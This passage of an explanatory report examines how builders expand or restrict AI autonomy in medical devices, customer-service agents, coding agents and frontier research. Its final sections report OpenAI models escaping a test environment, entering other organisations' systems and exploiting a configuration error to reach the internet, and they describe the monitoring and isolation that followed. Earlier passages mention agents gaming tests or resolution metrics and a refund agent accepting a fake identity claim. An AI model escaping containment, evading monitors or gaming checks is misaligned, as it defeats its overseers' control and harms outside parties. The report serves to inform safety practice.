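Later work tested the program in ways that didn't depend on the survival estimate. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazards in sepsis treatment and checked the program against them. This can catch a dangerous recommendation, but a program can avoid all four hazards and still be no better than a doctor. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment on how the advice changes what doctors prescribe. In some of its 24 patient scenarios, the program agreed with past doctors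 on both treatments, and in others it agreed on only one. Miller wanted this kind of joint test for diagnostic programs.

Yu and Huang (2023) still described evaluation as a severe challenge for learned sepsis policies in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*. In June 2026, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* said such policies require careful validation and prospective testing before deployment. The AI Clinician is therefore a case where builders started with an advisory system and kept it advisory because they lacked the evidence to justify more autonomy.

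### Insulin pumps took over one dose at a time

Automated insulin delivery has gone the other way. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they need a steady background supply and a larger dose with each meal. Many wear a glucose sensor and a small pump.

The first automatic insulin pumps resembled SEDASYS because their only automatic action was to stop the drug when glucose got too low. In 2016, the FDA approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which could also raise the background supply of insulin. Engineers call this a hybrid closed loop because the user still has to estimate the carbohydrate in each meal and approve a dose for it.

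Meals are hard to automate because insulin injected under the skin works slowly. In a simple model where its effect peaks after an hour, the share of a dose that has yet to act after *t* hours is

$$(1+t)\,e^{-t}$$

Half an hour after a dose of insulin, 91% of its effect is still to come. The figure is 74% after one hour and 41% after two. Food can raise glucose well before most of the insulin has acted. A pump that waits for the sensor to detect a meal therefore doses late, and a large dose to catch up will keep working long after the food has been absorbed.

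An insulin pump can add insulin but can't remove it. Suppose each unit lowers a person's glucose by 50 milligrams per decilitre, and the current level is 150. If the pump has given two units too many, glucose will fall towards 50, which is low enough to cause confusion and may lead to a seizure if it falls further. With two units too few, it will rise towards 250, which does damage if it happens often over many years but can be corrected with more insulin. Going without insulin altogether is dangerous within hours or days, so stopping the pump is only safe for a while.

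A cautious controller therefore subtracts the insulin that hasn't acted yet:

$$\text{dose}=\frac{\text{glucose}-\text{target}}{\text{fall per unit}}-\text{insulin still to act}$$

If a person needs two units of insulin to bring their glucose from 220 to a target of 120, but 1.5 units from lunch have yet to act, the controller gives only 0.5. Builders also add hard limits, such as a maximum rate and a cut-off when glucose is low or falling fast. If the sensor fails, the pump returns to a preset rate.

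Regulators let a pump raise the dose of insulin, which lingers for hours, though SEDASYS couldn't raise the dose of a sedative that fades in minutes. The difference is who else is available. A sedated patient has a nurse in the room who can press a button, so asking for approval takes little effort. A person with diabetes is often asleep when the dose needs to change, and without automation, the pump usually delivers a fixed rate that nobody is watching.

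Builders then allowed the pump to do more, step by step. Later systems added automatic correction doses for high glucose. With the iLet, which the FDA cleared in 2023, users no longer count carbohydrates and instead announce roughly whether a meal is smaller than usual, usual or larger. Trials in 2025 and 2026 have removed the need for this announcement.

An insulin pump that doesn't need the user to announce meals can do worse than a hybrid pump used perfectly and still be the better choice for many people. Suppose a hybrid pump keeps glucose in the healthy range 75% of the time on days when the user announces every meal, and 55% on days when they announce none. A fully automatic pump that manages 65% every day would be better for anyone who forgets on more than half of days. A trial that enrols only careful users would miss this benefit. Low glucose needs to be measured separately, because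 a pump can improve average glucose by dosing aggressively, which risks more lows.

### Changes the FDA approves in advance

Expanding what a pump is allowed to do, or even repairing its software, can require another regulatory review. The FDA received a correction for faults in SEDASYS's monitoring software on 17 December 2015 and approved it on 15 March 2016, according to beudamed, a database of medical devices. Johnson & Johnson gave up on the machine that same March. A company that wants to retrain a model several times a year can't easily wait three months each time.

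In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve some changes before the company makes them. The company submits a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the agency's guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

1. A list of the specific changes the company intends to make.
2. A protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests and the results the new version must achieve before release.
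3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. If a new version fails its tests, the company can't release it under the plan. Changes outside the list must follow the ordinary rules, which often require another application.

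An insulin pump's maker might use such a plan to retrain the part of the software that detects meals. The protocol could require the new version to detect at least as many meals as the old one, with no more false alarms, in recordings that weren't used in training. A false alarm could cause the pump to give insulin when the user hasn't eaten. Removing the need for users to announce meals would be a much bigger change, and the company would probably have to apply again.

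The guidance also allows the software to change automatically, including in ways that differ between hospitals or patients. In terms of the five questions about autonomy, the plan lets a product learn after its sale, but the company and the FDA decide beforehand what it may learn. This requires a test that can distinguish a better version from a worse one. A maker can check a meal detector against meals that people ate. For a sepsis policy, the easiest test would be the same kind of off-policy score that made the AI Clinician look better than doctors, and passing it would be very weak evidence that a new version was better.

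## Language-model agents in customer service and office work

Software companies can usually redesign a customer-service agent without asking a regulator. Salesforce, which makes customer-management software, sells agents under the name Agentforce that answer questions, look up orders and handle refunds. During 2025, the company began specifying in advance some of the steps that its agents had been choosing themselves.

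In October 2025, Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* reported that 12,000 of Salesforce's more than 150,000 customers used Agentforce. Nancy Xu, a Salesforce vice-president, said that making agents predictable at scale was one of the biggest barriers for companies that had tested them in small trials.

### The failures Salesforce named

In December 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that Salesforce's executives trusted language models less than they had a year earlier. Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice-president of product marketing, said so on the record. Salesforce was moving parts of Agentforce to what it calls deterministic automation, steps that run the same way every time.

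Wallstreetcn's *“Illusions” affect “reliability”!* (2025), a summary of that report, describes two of the failures behind the change. Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, Agentforce's chief technology officer, said that models began to omit instructions when given more than eight. Vivint, a home security company with 2.5 million customers, instructed its agent to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation, but the agent sometimes didn't, for no clear reason. Vivint and Salesforce then added a trigger that sends the survey every time.

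Salesforce had described a third failure two months earlier. In *Agentforce’s Agent Graph*, Phil Mui, who runs Agentforce's software engineering, gives the example of a home builder's agent that helps visitors fill in an inquiry form. If a visitor asks about the weather in Austin, the agent may lose track of the form. Mui says Salesforce's most sophisticated customers were struggling with this problem.

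In all three cases, the model could do what the company wanted, such as send a survey or ask the next question on a form, but it didn't do so reliably. Missing a survey does little harm, but an agent that skips an identity check can give money to a stranger.

Companies often respond to such a failure by adding to the agent's instructions. Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of Salesforce's AI business, told TechTarget that this leads to a "prompt doom loop", because a model follows complicated instructions less reliably. If a company with eight instructions adds a ninth making the survey compulsory, the agent may start sending the survey and stop doing something else.

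### A refund with and without Agent Script

Salesforce found the same weakness while testing an early refund agent. When an engineer typed "my very valid and very verified email", the agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared to issue the refund. Mui explains in *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* that the model was interpreting the words plausibly, as language models do, but the company needed it to enforce a rule.

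Suppose a customer asks a shop to refund a $60 kettle. In the original design, each time the customer writes, the model gets a page of instructions, the conversation so far and a set of tools, and chooses what to do next. The instructions are to verify the customer's identity, find the order, check that the purchase is less than 30 days old, pass any refund above $100 to a person, pay the refund, and send a survey. The model will usually take these steps in the right sequence, but if it wrongly treats the customer's identity as verified, no other part of the system stops the payment.

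Agent Script is a language for fixing some of these steps in advance. The shop divides the job into small tasks and writes down which task can follow which, and under what conditions. A program called Agent Graph tracks the current task and moves to the next only when the conditions hold. Mui says it uses finite state machines, the same technique that game studios have long used to control characters. According to Salesforce's guide for software architects, the model runs only where the designer has written a prompt, so anybody reading the script can see which parts depend on the model.

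The kettle refund would now begin with an identity task. The model asks for the customer's email address and extracts it from her reply. A function then sends a code to the address on the order and checks what she types back. The refund task opens only if the codes match, however persuasive she is. Ordinary code compares the date and the price with the shop's limits, and a trigger sends the survey when the conversation ends.

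| Step | Original design | With Agent Script |
|---|---|---|
| Work out what the customer wants | Model | Model |
| Ask for her details | Model | Model |
| Check her identity | Model | Code |
| Check the date and price | Model | Code |
| Decide whether to pay | Model | Code |
| Explain the result | Model | Model |
| Send the survey | Model | Code |

If a customer asks about another parcel halfway through a refund, the model can answer her, and the system still has a record that the refund is unfinished. Mui recommends asking how much "subjectiveness" each step can tolerate. An identity check can tolerate none because it has a right answer, but there are many good ways to ask for an order number.

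The scripted version can still go wrong. If a customer asks to exchange the kettle, the model may mistake this for a refund request and start the wrong task. A customer who has lost access to her old email account will fail the identity check every time, so the shop needs a way to pass her to a person. And if the shop enters the wrong refund limit, the code will apply it to everyone. Mui also warns against scripting the whole conversation, because fixed decision trees fail when a customer says something their designers didn't expect.

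Cost is another reason to use code. TechStory reports that Salesforce wants to avoid running a large model on instructions that simple logic can handle. The company uses smaller models, with about 8 to 32 billion parameters, to choose which part of the system should take a request. Many of these decisions take around 50 milliseconds.

### Salesforce's reply

A Salesforce spokesperson denied that the company was backtracking and said it was being more intentional about how it used language models, according to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*. Thattai went further in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, telling Morgan that the company had said "from the start" that a language model alone was not enough, and that an agent also needed access to a company's data, a reliable way to carry out its processes, and tools for monitoring the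 results.

Vernon Keenan, who runs a consultancy and a website about Salesforce, argues in *What the “Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs” crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy* that journalists were judging business software as though it were a chatbot. A bank can't rely on a model to remember every step that the law requires, so agents for banks were always going to need fixed controls. But Keenan accepts that the early failures were real, and that customers were right to question companies that had advertised autonomy without guardrails.

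Thattai and Keenan are probably right about what large businesses need, but Salesforce built the looser design first. Mui writes that its early systems prompted a leading model, retrieved some relevant information and returned an answer. The team started treating the model as one component of a larger program only when these systems ran real workloads.

Agent Script therefore meets the test for a retreat. Salesforce had a more autonomous design in use, could have kept selling it, and recorded its reasons at the time, some of them before the press took an interest. The retreat was partial, since each customer decides how much to script. It also concerned only who chooses the steps, so an agent that uses Agent Script can still pay a refund without a person's approval. A shop may be more willing to allow this once it knows the agent can't skip the identity check.

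Salesforce expects the scripts to become less strict. Salesforce's *The “Intern” in the Machine* compares today's agents to interns, who get a script when they start and more freedom as they prove reliable. It acknowledges that fixed steps may look like a regression, but says the script "allows the agent to be hired in the first place".

### The rule about competitors

Salesforce has removed one strict rule from the agent that serves its own customers. The company had first given the agent a broad instruction to be helpful, and the agent started recommending competitors' software. Salesforce then forbade it to mention any other company's products. As a result, the agent could no longer help customers connect Microsoft Teams to Salesforce, because Microsoft was on the list of competitors.

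Salesforce replaced the ban with the goal of acting in the customer's best interest while remaining a Salesforce employee. It says the agent could then help customers connect other products without sending business to rivals. The company concluded that agents work best when people "tell them what to achieve, not how to achieve it".

That advice and Agent Script address different problems, though they seem to contradict each other. Code can check whether a customer has entered the right six digits, but it can't easily tell whether a mention of Microsoft is useful advice or free advertising, because that depends on the rest of the conversation. The ban failed because it replaced a judgment that the model could make fairly well with a simple test.

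Salesforce's account includes no figures from before and after the change, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The Information found in December 2025 that the agent answered some requests for technical help with a list of links instead of asking for details or discussing the problem. Salesforce's spokesperson replied that the agent was helping to resolve more problems than ever, and that the company expected the number of resolved conversations to grow by 90% that financial year. Both accounts could be true if the agent was giving narrower answers to many more people.

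### How errors accumulate

Thattai told Morgan that 90% consistency is not acceptable in finance or health care. An agent can fall to that level even if it is very good at each step. If every step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and nobody corrects any mistakes, the probability that all *n* steps succeed is

$$P = p^n$$

| Success at each step | All 10 steps succeed | All 100 steps succeed |
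|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a ten-step task about 90% of the time and a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can take with the same chance of finishing correctly.

This is also why it helps to move steps into code. If the model handles only four of the ten steps in a refund, and the code for the other six works, the success rate rises from 90% to 96%.

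The formula can be far too pessimistic if an agent notices its own mistakes. Suppose it detects a share *c* of its errors and gets one more try at each, with the same chance of success as before. The success rate per step becomes

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,c\,p$$

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, catches and undoes 90% of its errors, and retries once after undoing an error, its success rate per step rises to 99.89%. It would then complete a hundred-step task about 90% of the time, up from 37%. But it has to be able to detect the error and undo it. Coding agents can often do both, because they can run tests and change the code again. An agent that refunds the wrong person may not learn of the mistake until somebody complains, and by then the money may be gone.

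Errors may also be concentrated in a few difficult cases. Suppose an agent handles nine out of ten customers perfectly but fails at 10% of the steps with the tenth. Its average success rate is 99% per step, but it would still complete about 90% of hundred-step tasks because all the failures would affect the same tenth of customers. If the company could recognise those customers early, it could send them to a person and leave the rest to the agent.

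The formula overestimates an agent's chance of completing a task if the agent gets worse as the task goes on. An early mistake can mislead it later, and a long conversation contains more distractions like the question about Austin. If the success rate per step starts at 99% and drops by 0.1 percentage points with every step, the agent completes only about 0.2% of hundred-step tasks. A company therefore has to test an agent on long tasks, because measuring single steps isn't enough to predict how it will do on them.

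Approval steps limit the damage from an agent's mistakes. Suppose a person checks the work after every ten steps of a hundred-step task, and finds and repairs every mistake. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the person does ten checks and makes about one repair. At 99.9%, the agent could run all hundred steps before a single check, and the person would find a mistake only about 10% of the time. If builders stop their agents so often because of errors, the limits on how long agents run between checks should loosen as models improve.

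### Agents in use in 2025

The study by Pan and colleagues, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes in detail the limits builders used. Between July and October 2025, the researchers circulated a survey of 47 optional questions and received 306 valid responses. They based their main results on the 86 responses that described agents in production or in pilot trials. They also interviewed 20 teams for 30 to 90 minutes each, 14 with agents in production and six with pilots.

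Sixty people answered the question about how many steps their agents ran before a person intervened. Of their agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Even if those 60 agents had been a random sample, the true share that ran for at most ten steps could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 80%.

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used structured workflows. One team's agent helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks, always in that order. People fixed the order, but the agent works by itself within each task. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and that team ran the agent in an isolated environment with strict automated checks on its work.

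The teams limited the number of steps because the problems were complex, the agents' plans varied from run to run, and long runs took time. But two-thirds of the survey respondents who answered a question about response times could accept waits of minutes or longer, and interviewed teams said that an agent taking several minutes was ten times faster than a person.

Reliability was a bigger concern. When 29 respondents ranked their challenges, 38% put technical performance, which included reliability, first. Many teams also could not quickly check whether an agent had done a task correctly. In the insurance example, the company may learn of a mistake only when it loses money or a patient's approval is late. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no formal set of test tasks, and 74% of the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods had people check the results.

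Besides limiting the number of steps, builders restricted what agents could access and change. One agent that investigates software failures can write a report for engineers but can't change the system it is investigating. Some agents have the same access rights as the employee using them, and others make changes that must pass automated checks before taking effect. About half of the surveyed agents served the company's own staff. Interviewed teams often started with internal users because mistakes do less harm inside the company and an expert is usually nearby.

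Fourteen of the 20 teams used their suppliers' models without extra training, and only one used a model trained with reinforcement learning. Teams said that extra training took a lot of work and that they might have to repeat it whenever the supplier released a new model. Even without extra training, a new model could break an agent that worked well with the old one, so some teams kept older models running.

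Some builders may have reduced their agents' autonomy before release. In the full survey, research prototypes ran for substantially more steps than deployed agents, which Pan and colleagues interpret as builders exploring autonomy first and restricting it on deployment. But the prototypes and deployed agents were different systems. Some prototypes may never have reached customers, and some deployed agents may have had tight limits from the beginning.

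Builders who restrict agents may still think agents are better than the alternatives. Among respondents who had compared their agent with ordinary software or with people doing the work, 83% preferred the agent. But only 39% reported making such a comparison, and a company that tried an agent and went back to its old software would probably not appear among the 86 deployed systems. The study also counts structured workflows as agents, so the 83% doesn't mean that builders preferred agents that choose their own steps.

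The sample is skewed towards people the researchers could reach. They found interviewees, mostly in the Americas, through their professional networks and then through further contacts. They advertised the survey at events about agents, in an online course and on social media. They recommend treating the results as evidence of how practitioners think, not as precise estimates for the whole industry. The reasons teams gave for limiting their agents are therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

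### Longer tasks in 2026

By September 2026, Salesforce was giving its agents more freedom while keeping the scripts. *Salesforce expands Agentforce with portfolio of AI agents* (Gibson, 2026) describes seven ready-made agents. Marshall, a supply-chain agent, follows fixed steps and records every action, while Hunter, a sales agent, can pursue a goal for weeks. Salesforce had also made Agent Script open source so that other companies could use it.

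A salesperson might ask Hunter to rescue deals that are likely to fall through before the end of the quarter. Hunter turns this into a measurable goal, makes a plan, and works out which tasks and tools it needs. It saves its progress between sessions and changes the plan when circumstances change. Some actions require the salesperson's approval. Hunter was still in a pilot at the time, with a general release planned for November.

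Hunter has much more control over its steps than the refund agent in Agent Script. Its work may also be better suited to that control, because if Hunter spends a day researching the wrong client, the salesperson loses some time and can redirect it, whereas a wrongly paid refund is hard to recover. The approvals can then cover the few actions that are hard to undo, such as offering a discount.

A task can last for weeks without the agent taking many steps between human checks. Hunter could research a client, draft an email, wait two days for approval, send the email and wait another week for an answer. It would have run for nine days but taken only a few steps between checks. *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Salesforce didn't specify in its announcement how customers set Hunter's limits or decide when it must ask for approval.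 Without those details, Hunter's long tasks can't be compared with the ten-step limits of 2025. The 2026 survey of British financial firms found that very few gave their agents much autonomy, so in at least one cautious industry, agents were widely used without being given much freedom.

Salesforce also published results from its customers. The travel company Engine fully resolves 50% of its chat inquiries with an agent, and Fin, another of the seven, resolves 79% of the conversations it handles for Anthropic. Salesforce chose these examples, and such figures depend heavily on what a company counts as resolved. If a conversation counts as resolved when the customer stops replying, an agent can raise its resolution rate by frustrating customers until they give up.

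The move to scripts doesn't seem to have reduced Salesforce's interest in automating customer service. In the quarter it reported on 2 December 2026, it completed its $3.6 billion purchase of the company behind Fin (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*). It had also agreed to pay $2.7 billion for Cresta, another company that automates customer service. Salesforce's quarterly revenue reached a record $11.63 billion, but most of its business doesn't depend on whether agents choose their own steps.

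## Coding and research agents, where limits are removed and added

Some builders of coding and data agents were removing fixed steps while Salesforce was adding them to its customer-service agents. A coding agent reads a program's files, changes the code, runs it, and tries again if it fails. Language-model agents have gained more freedom in software than in customer service or finance, although a scripted system did very well in software at first.

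### Fixing bugs in a fixed order

In 2024, Xia and colleagues built Agentless, a system that fixes bugs without letting the language model plan its own steps. Suppose users report that a calendar program crashes on 29 February. As *Agentless* (2024) explains, the system works through three phases:

1. Localization. The model reads the bug report and an outline of the project, and lists the files that might contain the fault. A separate search adds files whose code seems relevant to the report. The model then narrows the list to particular functions or lines.
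2. Repair. The model gets the code from those places, along with the report, and writes several possible patches.
3. Validation. The model writes several tests meant to reproduce the crash, and the system runs them on the original code to choose the best one. It uses that test and the project's existing tests to rank the patches, and submits the top one.

In each phase of Agentless, the model does the difficult reasoning, but ordinary code controls what input it receives and when. That makes Agentless a workflow in Anthropic's sense. At the time, it matched or beat agents with more freedom and cost less to run.

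Freer agents cost more partly because the model normally rereads the whole history of the task at every turn. If each turn adds *k* words, then after *n* turns the model has read

$$\frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

words in total. With 1,000 words per turn, that is 55,000 words after 10 turns and 820,000 after 40. Suppliers charge less for text the model has recently read, which narrows the gap. Agentless avoids most of this cost by giving the model only selected pieces of code at each step.

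The fixed order also has a serious weakness. *PatchPilot* (2025) ranks Agentless as the best of the systems with human-written plans, but points out that it can't revise its diagnosis when the patches fail their tests. If the calendar crashes because of a file that the first phase overlooked, every patch will fail. An agent can read the error message and open the overlooked file, but Agentless can't go back to look for it.

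Suppose the first phase finds the right place for 70% of bugs. The system can't properly fix more than 70%, however good the model becomes at writing patches. An agent with the same odds on each attempt, which catches half of its wrong diagnoses and retries each once, finds the right place for about 80%. This advantage depends on the model being able to detect its mistakes. A weak model may misread the failure and spend a lot of money searching the wrong files.

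Agents with more freedom overtook Agentless as models improved. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real bug reports from public software projects, rose from the low 70s to nearly 80% in the last weeks of 2025, according to Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution*. Agentless's fixed sequence of steps remained useful for training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses a simplified version of it in reinforcement learning so that training can focus on writing good patches.

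Xia and colleagues offered Agentless as an alternative to other people's agents. It doesn't count as a retreat, because they did not have a more autonomous product of their own to withdraw.

### Builders who took structure out

Vercel, a company that hosts websites, has described giving an agent more autonomy. Its internal agent, d0, answers employees' questions about company data by writing database queries. According to ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools*, the first version had 18 specialised tools, long instructions, and code that managed what the model could see, and it succeeded 80% of the time.

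Vercel then replaced this with a single tool for running text commands. The model, Claude Opus 4.5, could now search the files describing the company's data with the same basic commands a programmer would use. The new version succeeded 100% of the time, ran 3.5 times as fast, took 42% fewer steps and used 37% fewer tokens, the pieces of words that suppliers charge for.

The importance of the rise from 80% to 100% depends on the number of test questions. Suppose the new version was no better than the old one and had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. It would still get five out of five about a third of the time, but 50 out of 50 only about once in 70,000 tries.

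Vercel had other reasons to prefer the simpler design. Plushcap's *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools*, a summary of a post by Vercel's Andrew Qu, describes the first version as fragile. Vercel also says too many tools confuse a model, and that its team no longer has to write a new tool for every business measure. Each specialised tool was built for questions the team expected employees to ask, so an unexpected question might fit none of them.

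Vercel gave the agent much more control over its steps but kept the agent's connection to the company's data warehouse read-only, so a bad plan can waste time or produce a wrong answer but can't delete the sales records.

Alation, which sells software for organising company data, had a similar experience with an agent that writes database queries. Its earlier design divided the work among several agents. Alation says in *Delete All the Code* that putting better models into that design brought no improvement, because it couldn't use their strengths. The company rewrote the system so that one model could plan a long task with a few well-made tools.

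Both accounts come from companies describing their own successes, and a team whose agent got worse after it removed structure would have less reason to write about it. But the accounts suggest why a limit can become outdated. Builders often add a fixed step because the current model does that step badly. The limit may then keep a better model from doing something it could do well, as Salesforce's ban on mentioning competitors did.

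### Why code suits autonomous agents

A coding agent can often find out within minutes whether its change works. For example, if a calendar app still crashes on 29 February after the change, the test fails, and the agent can use the error message to try again without asking anyone.

Mistakes in code are also relatively easy to undo, unlike a wrong dose of insulin. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code, so they can restore one if a change turns out badly. They can also let an agent work on a separate copy, which doesn't affect customers until somebody puts it into use.

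Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives similar reasons why people can supervise coding agents without approving every action. People can test software, compare versions and review changes before release. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, so Anthropic thinks trust may develop more slowly there.

Tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for. An agent could make the calendar pass by having it skip 29 February, and nobody would notice until a user tried to book an appointment on that day. Restoring old code also can't recover a deleted customer record or recall an email. Autonomy therefore suits software work mainly before the code affects live systems.

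### How much freedom users give coding agents

Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works in each turn, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew much more than the median, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users joined.

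Turn length rose smoothly across model releases. Anthropic concludes that better models can't be the whole explanation, and that agents could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, since a faster model can do the same work in less time. Anthropic also sells the agent, so it benefits if customers trust the agent with more.

Data from Anthropic's own staff provide better evidence. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If people had only become careless, the success rate should not have risen.

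By default, Claude Code stops for approval before each action, but users can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Some of the increase may be because people who distrusted the agent were probably less likely to reach 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used the agent around ten times. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. The agent also stops itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

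Anthropic separately examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as involving a person when none was involved, so the true figures may be lower. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the sample is a poor guide to other industries. The ten-step limits that Pan and colleagues found came from a wider range of work.

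Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, so requiring approval for those alone would greatly reduce review time. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and a person needs ten seconds to review each one, reviewing them all takes almost three hours, while reviewing the eight irreversible ones takes 80 seconds. This works only if the system can recognise an irreversible action before taking it, and a command that looks routine may delete something important.

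### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI uses coding agents to help develop its next models, and its report *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how well they do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, grouped by how long the tasks would have taken a person.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
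|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates varied greatly with the kind of work. From 1 August to 18 October, they succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs models and serves them to users.

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increase doesn't measure only improvement in the agents. If researchers delegated only those two kinds of task, an increase in monitoring from 10% to 40% of the tasks would raise the overall success rate from about 30% to about 47%, even if the agents had not improved.

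An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using. If a person would need *T* hours for a task, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and giving instructions and checking the result takes *c* hours, then delegating saves time on average when

$$pT > c$$

If an agent succeeds at a three-hour task 46% of the time, delegating the task saves time on average when instructions and checking (*c*) take less than about 83 minutes. At a 25% success rate, the limit is 45 minutes. An automated test can keep *c* very small. The formula leaves out the price of running the agent, and it applies only if failures do no damage and the researcher can recognise them. Salesforce's customers can't assume either condition when an agent pays refunds.

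OpenAI's researchers want the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. More than two-thirds of the researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. A researcher who had to approve every action of four agents could do little else, so working this way requires letting agents take many actions without approval.

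People still choose research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system, according to a report OpenAI published in September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). High-level planning made up a very small part of what the agents wrote. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. In interviews for the November report, researchers still criticised the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop".

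Anthropic instead estimates the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, which rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, The Rundown AI reports. Claude counted as leading a task when it completed most of the work from a broad instruction, under human supervision. In one example, Claude diagnosed a broken data-processing system, repaired it and tested the repair, choosing all the technical steps itself. Before the fix could affect anyone else, Claude asked an engineer whether to put it into use.

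### Amazon adds a second reviewer

Companies have also added limits after agents caused trouble. In December 2025, a service at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, went down after an engineer let a coding agent work on it. According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder, AWS had treated its agents as extensions of the engineers using them, with the same permissions. The engineer didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required for such a change.

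Amazon blamed the incident on "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", saying that the engineer's account had broader permissions than expected and that its tool asks for authorisation by default. It still introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack noted that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

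Both descriptions of the cause can be true. An agent can choose a harmful step, and a well-configured account can stop that step from affecting customers. Amazon's remedy addressed the account but did not change how the agent plans.

Whether Amazon adopted a stricter rule is less certain. In March 2026, after problems with Amazon's shopping website, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer to approve any change made with AI help, according to The Decoder. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had introduced no such requirement. It said only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice an agent had drawn from an outdated internal document.

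If Amazon did have such a rule, it would take a lot of senior engineers' time. Suppose ten engineers each produce five changes a day with an agent's help, and a senior engineer needs 15 minutes to review each one. The reviews would take 12.5 hours a day, more than one senior engineer can do. Requiring review only for access to live systems takes far less time, because engineers can make and test many changes before any of them reaches a customer.

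An approval rule also wouldn't prevent every failure of the kind Amazon described. If an agent only gives advice, the person who carries it out has already approved the action. A second reviewer who trusts the same outdated document may approve it too.

### OpenAI restricts access

OpenAI made larger changes in 2026. In July, some of its models escaped a controlled test environment and entered other organisations' computer systems. Fortune reported in August that the company had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold. A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's monitors had detected a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

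The pauses ended, but OpenAI kept new restrictions on access. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported the change in October, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the wider system in November. As EconoTimes describes it, the limits depend on the stage a model has reached:

- During research, the model trains on isolated computers without live internet access. Monitors track all its activity. If it reaches the internet anyway, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically.
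- Before employees use the model for other work, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees can then use it with access to the internet and company systems.
- Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and examines the alerts from internal use. Outside organisations also test its most capable models.

Judged by the five questions about autonomy, these rules mostly limit what a model can do and when it may proceed. The model still plans its own work instead of following a script. OpenAI uses that planning ability to test the barriers by having teams of models look for ways to escape or reach the internet.

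OpenAI's removal of internet access meets much of the test for a retreat. The company had allowed wider access, could have kept it, and published its reasons soon after the change. But the restriction applies to training rather than to a finished product, and a model that passes the review gets internet access back. This makes the restriction more like probation than like Salesforce's decision to write down the steps of a refund.

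OpenAI also found that limiting one model doesn't necessarily reduce research overall. On 7 August, it restricted its Astra model to more secure computers because early evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. According to the September report, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% over the following week. Other models' allocation rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop, as researchers moved much of their work to models with fewer restrictions. Those figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

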